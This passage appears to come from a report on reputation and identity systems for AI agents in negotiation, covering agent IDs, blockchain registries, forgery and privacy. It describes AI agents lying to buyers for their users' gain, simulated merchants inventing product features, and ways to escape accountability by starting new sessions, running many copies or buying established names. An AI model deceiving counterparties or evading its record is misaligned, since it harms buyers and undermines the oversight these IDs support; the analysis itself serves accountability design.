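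| A bad record follows | How the liar can escape it | Who loses business if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The running copy | Start a new session | The user, until the next session |
| The model | Switch to another model | Everyone who uses the model |
| The operator that runs it | Use another operator | The operator and all its users |
| The user | Open a new account | The user |

A record attached only to the running copy of an agent deters almost no deception, because a user can easily start another copy. Attaching the record to the model instead spreads the loss across too many users. If a million users share a model, one who instructs it to lie keeps the whole gain and bears about a millionth of the damage to its reputation. *Sustaining Group Reputation* describes how groups can protect a shared reputation by sharing information among members and punishing their own. An operator could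 do both, because it may hold logs of what its users' agents said and can close accounts, but it has reason to do so only if it loses customers when those agents lie.

It seems best to penalize the user who profits from a lie, whether a person or a firm, because the user has an incentive to avoid penalties. But a buyer also wants a record to predict how an agent will behave, and for that it needs to know which model is running and under what instructions. A user's excellent record may be little help in predicting how a model installed yesterday will behave. So a useful record would identify both the user and the version of the system.

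Several ordinary operations break the connection between an agent's past and its future. Chan and colleagues suggest how IDs could handle some of them. An instance that a user saves and reloads should keep its ID. If a user regenerates an answer and continues both versions of the conversation, each branch should have its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. A system should get a new ID after further training or a change to its underlying model. But a user could paste the old conversation into a new session, carrying over everything except the ID. Operators may also neglect updates. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without revising the document describing its safety testing.

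A seller that can copy itself may profit from lying even if every lie is exposed, a problem that human traders rarely pose. With δ at 0.9, all later business is worth 225 to a seller that does one job at a time. If it runs 23 copies under one trusted name, and each copy lies about a cheap job, they gain 230 in total before any buyer can warn another. Buyers could refuse to deal with a name that already has many deals open, but they would need a shared record of open deals.

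Reputation can fail to deter lying if either the buyer's or the seller's agent loses its memory of past negotiations. A buyer's agent that starts each negotiation afresh won't recognise a seller who lied to it last week, even if the seller has kept its name. A seller's agent without memory may not know that an earlier lie lost it business, and Yang and colleagues' simulated merchants went back to inventing product features when they did not retain what they had learned. Keeping the record outside the agent solves the buyer's problem if the agent looks it up, but solves the seller's only if whoever writes the agent's instructions also reads the record.

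### Identity systems for agents

In Chan and colleagues' proposal, an ID contains a unique identifier and other information, such as test results, certificates and past incidents, or links to that information. When one agent starts others, their IDs would also link them. If a user's agent started several others, perhaps with different operators, to make scam calls, investigators could follow the links back to the original agent and its user. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) similarly argues for identifiers that connect an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deploys it.

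Such IDs would have to withstand forgery. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to a trusted issuer, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to its own agent. Chan and colleagues argue that existing encryption, digital signatures and standards for labelling content could counter all three. These methods can show that an ID is authentic, but they can't show that its list of incidents is complete or stop a user from lending it to someone else. Users may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could damage their reputation, the same risk that is supposed to keep them honest. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that thieves could steal IDs and that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users.

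Some newer designs have no central issuer. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, represents each agent by a token in a public registry. A second registry holds feedback from the agent's clients, and a third holds the results of independent checks on its work. Anyone can register more agents, so a new name costs little more than a transaction fee. An owner can also sell the token, and the buyer takes over a record that someone else earned. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which less skilled sellers buy names from more skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless.

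*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) likewise prefers identifiers that owners generate cryptographically, such as decentralised identifiers (DIDs). No two agents anywhere share such an identifier, even without a central provider, but one agent can have many. The paper also describes how an agent's identities in different domains could be combined into an overall view that records where each part came from. This would help an honest agent carry its reputation into a new market, but a dishonest agent would leave its other identities unconnected, so buyers would still have to treat an agent without connected identities as a newcomer.

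None of these designs has much of a record yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded in a November update that such frameworks were at an early stage and it was too soon to judge whether they would be effective or practical. Proof of an agent's identity helps against impostors, but deterring lies also requires making it harder or less worthwhile to switch to a new identity, through a fee, a period of distrust or a limit of one identity per person. A system that lets anyone create identifiers freely leaves these measures to the markets that use it.

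### Accountability and privacy

A lasting ID makes it easier to hold an agent responsible, but also to track its user. Chan and colleagues warn that times and details in incident reports could reveal who the user is, and that thieves or governments could obtain an operator's list of which IDs belong to which accounts. Companies could record an ID wherever it appears, as they do with browser cookies, and use what they learn to influence the agent. Services might also rank users by traits that correlate with fraud, and turn away honest people. A forged or stolen ID could get its innocent owner accused, so Chan and colleagues advise against treating IDs as conclusive evidence.

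For these reasons they recommend limited trials. If IDs are required at all, they suggest requiring them where an agent can do the most harm, such as in making large payments or contacting people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with limits on how much those agents can do. In negotiation, this could mean letting an unidentified agent make small deals but requiring it to identify itself before a large one, where the gain from lying is greatest.

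Even a seller who never lies might want a new name for each deal, because buyers could use what it revealed in earlier deals to hold down later prices (the ratchet effect). A record could protect such a seller by showing whether its past claims proved true without showing the costs it claimed or the prices it accepted.

Friedman and Resnick's once-only names offer a similar compromise. A seller would have one permanent name in each market, and nobody could connect that name with its real identity or its names in other markets. Buyers could punish a seller for lying in their market without learning what it had charged elsewhere. However, a seller known as a liar in one market could start again in another with a clean record, so the arrangement deters lying best when each market is large enough that losing access to it would hurt the seller.
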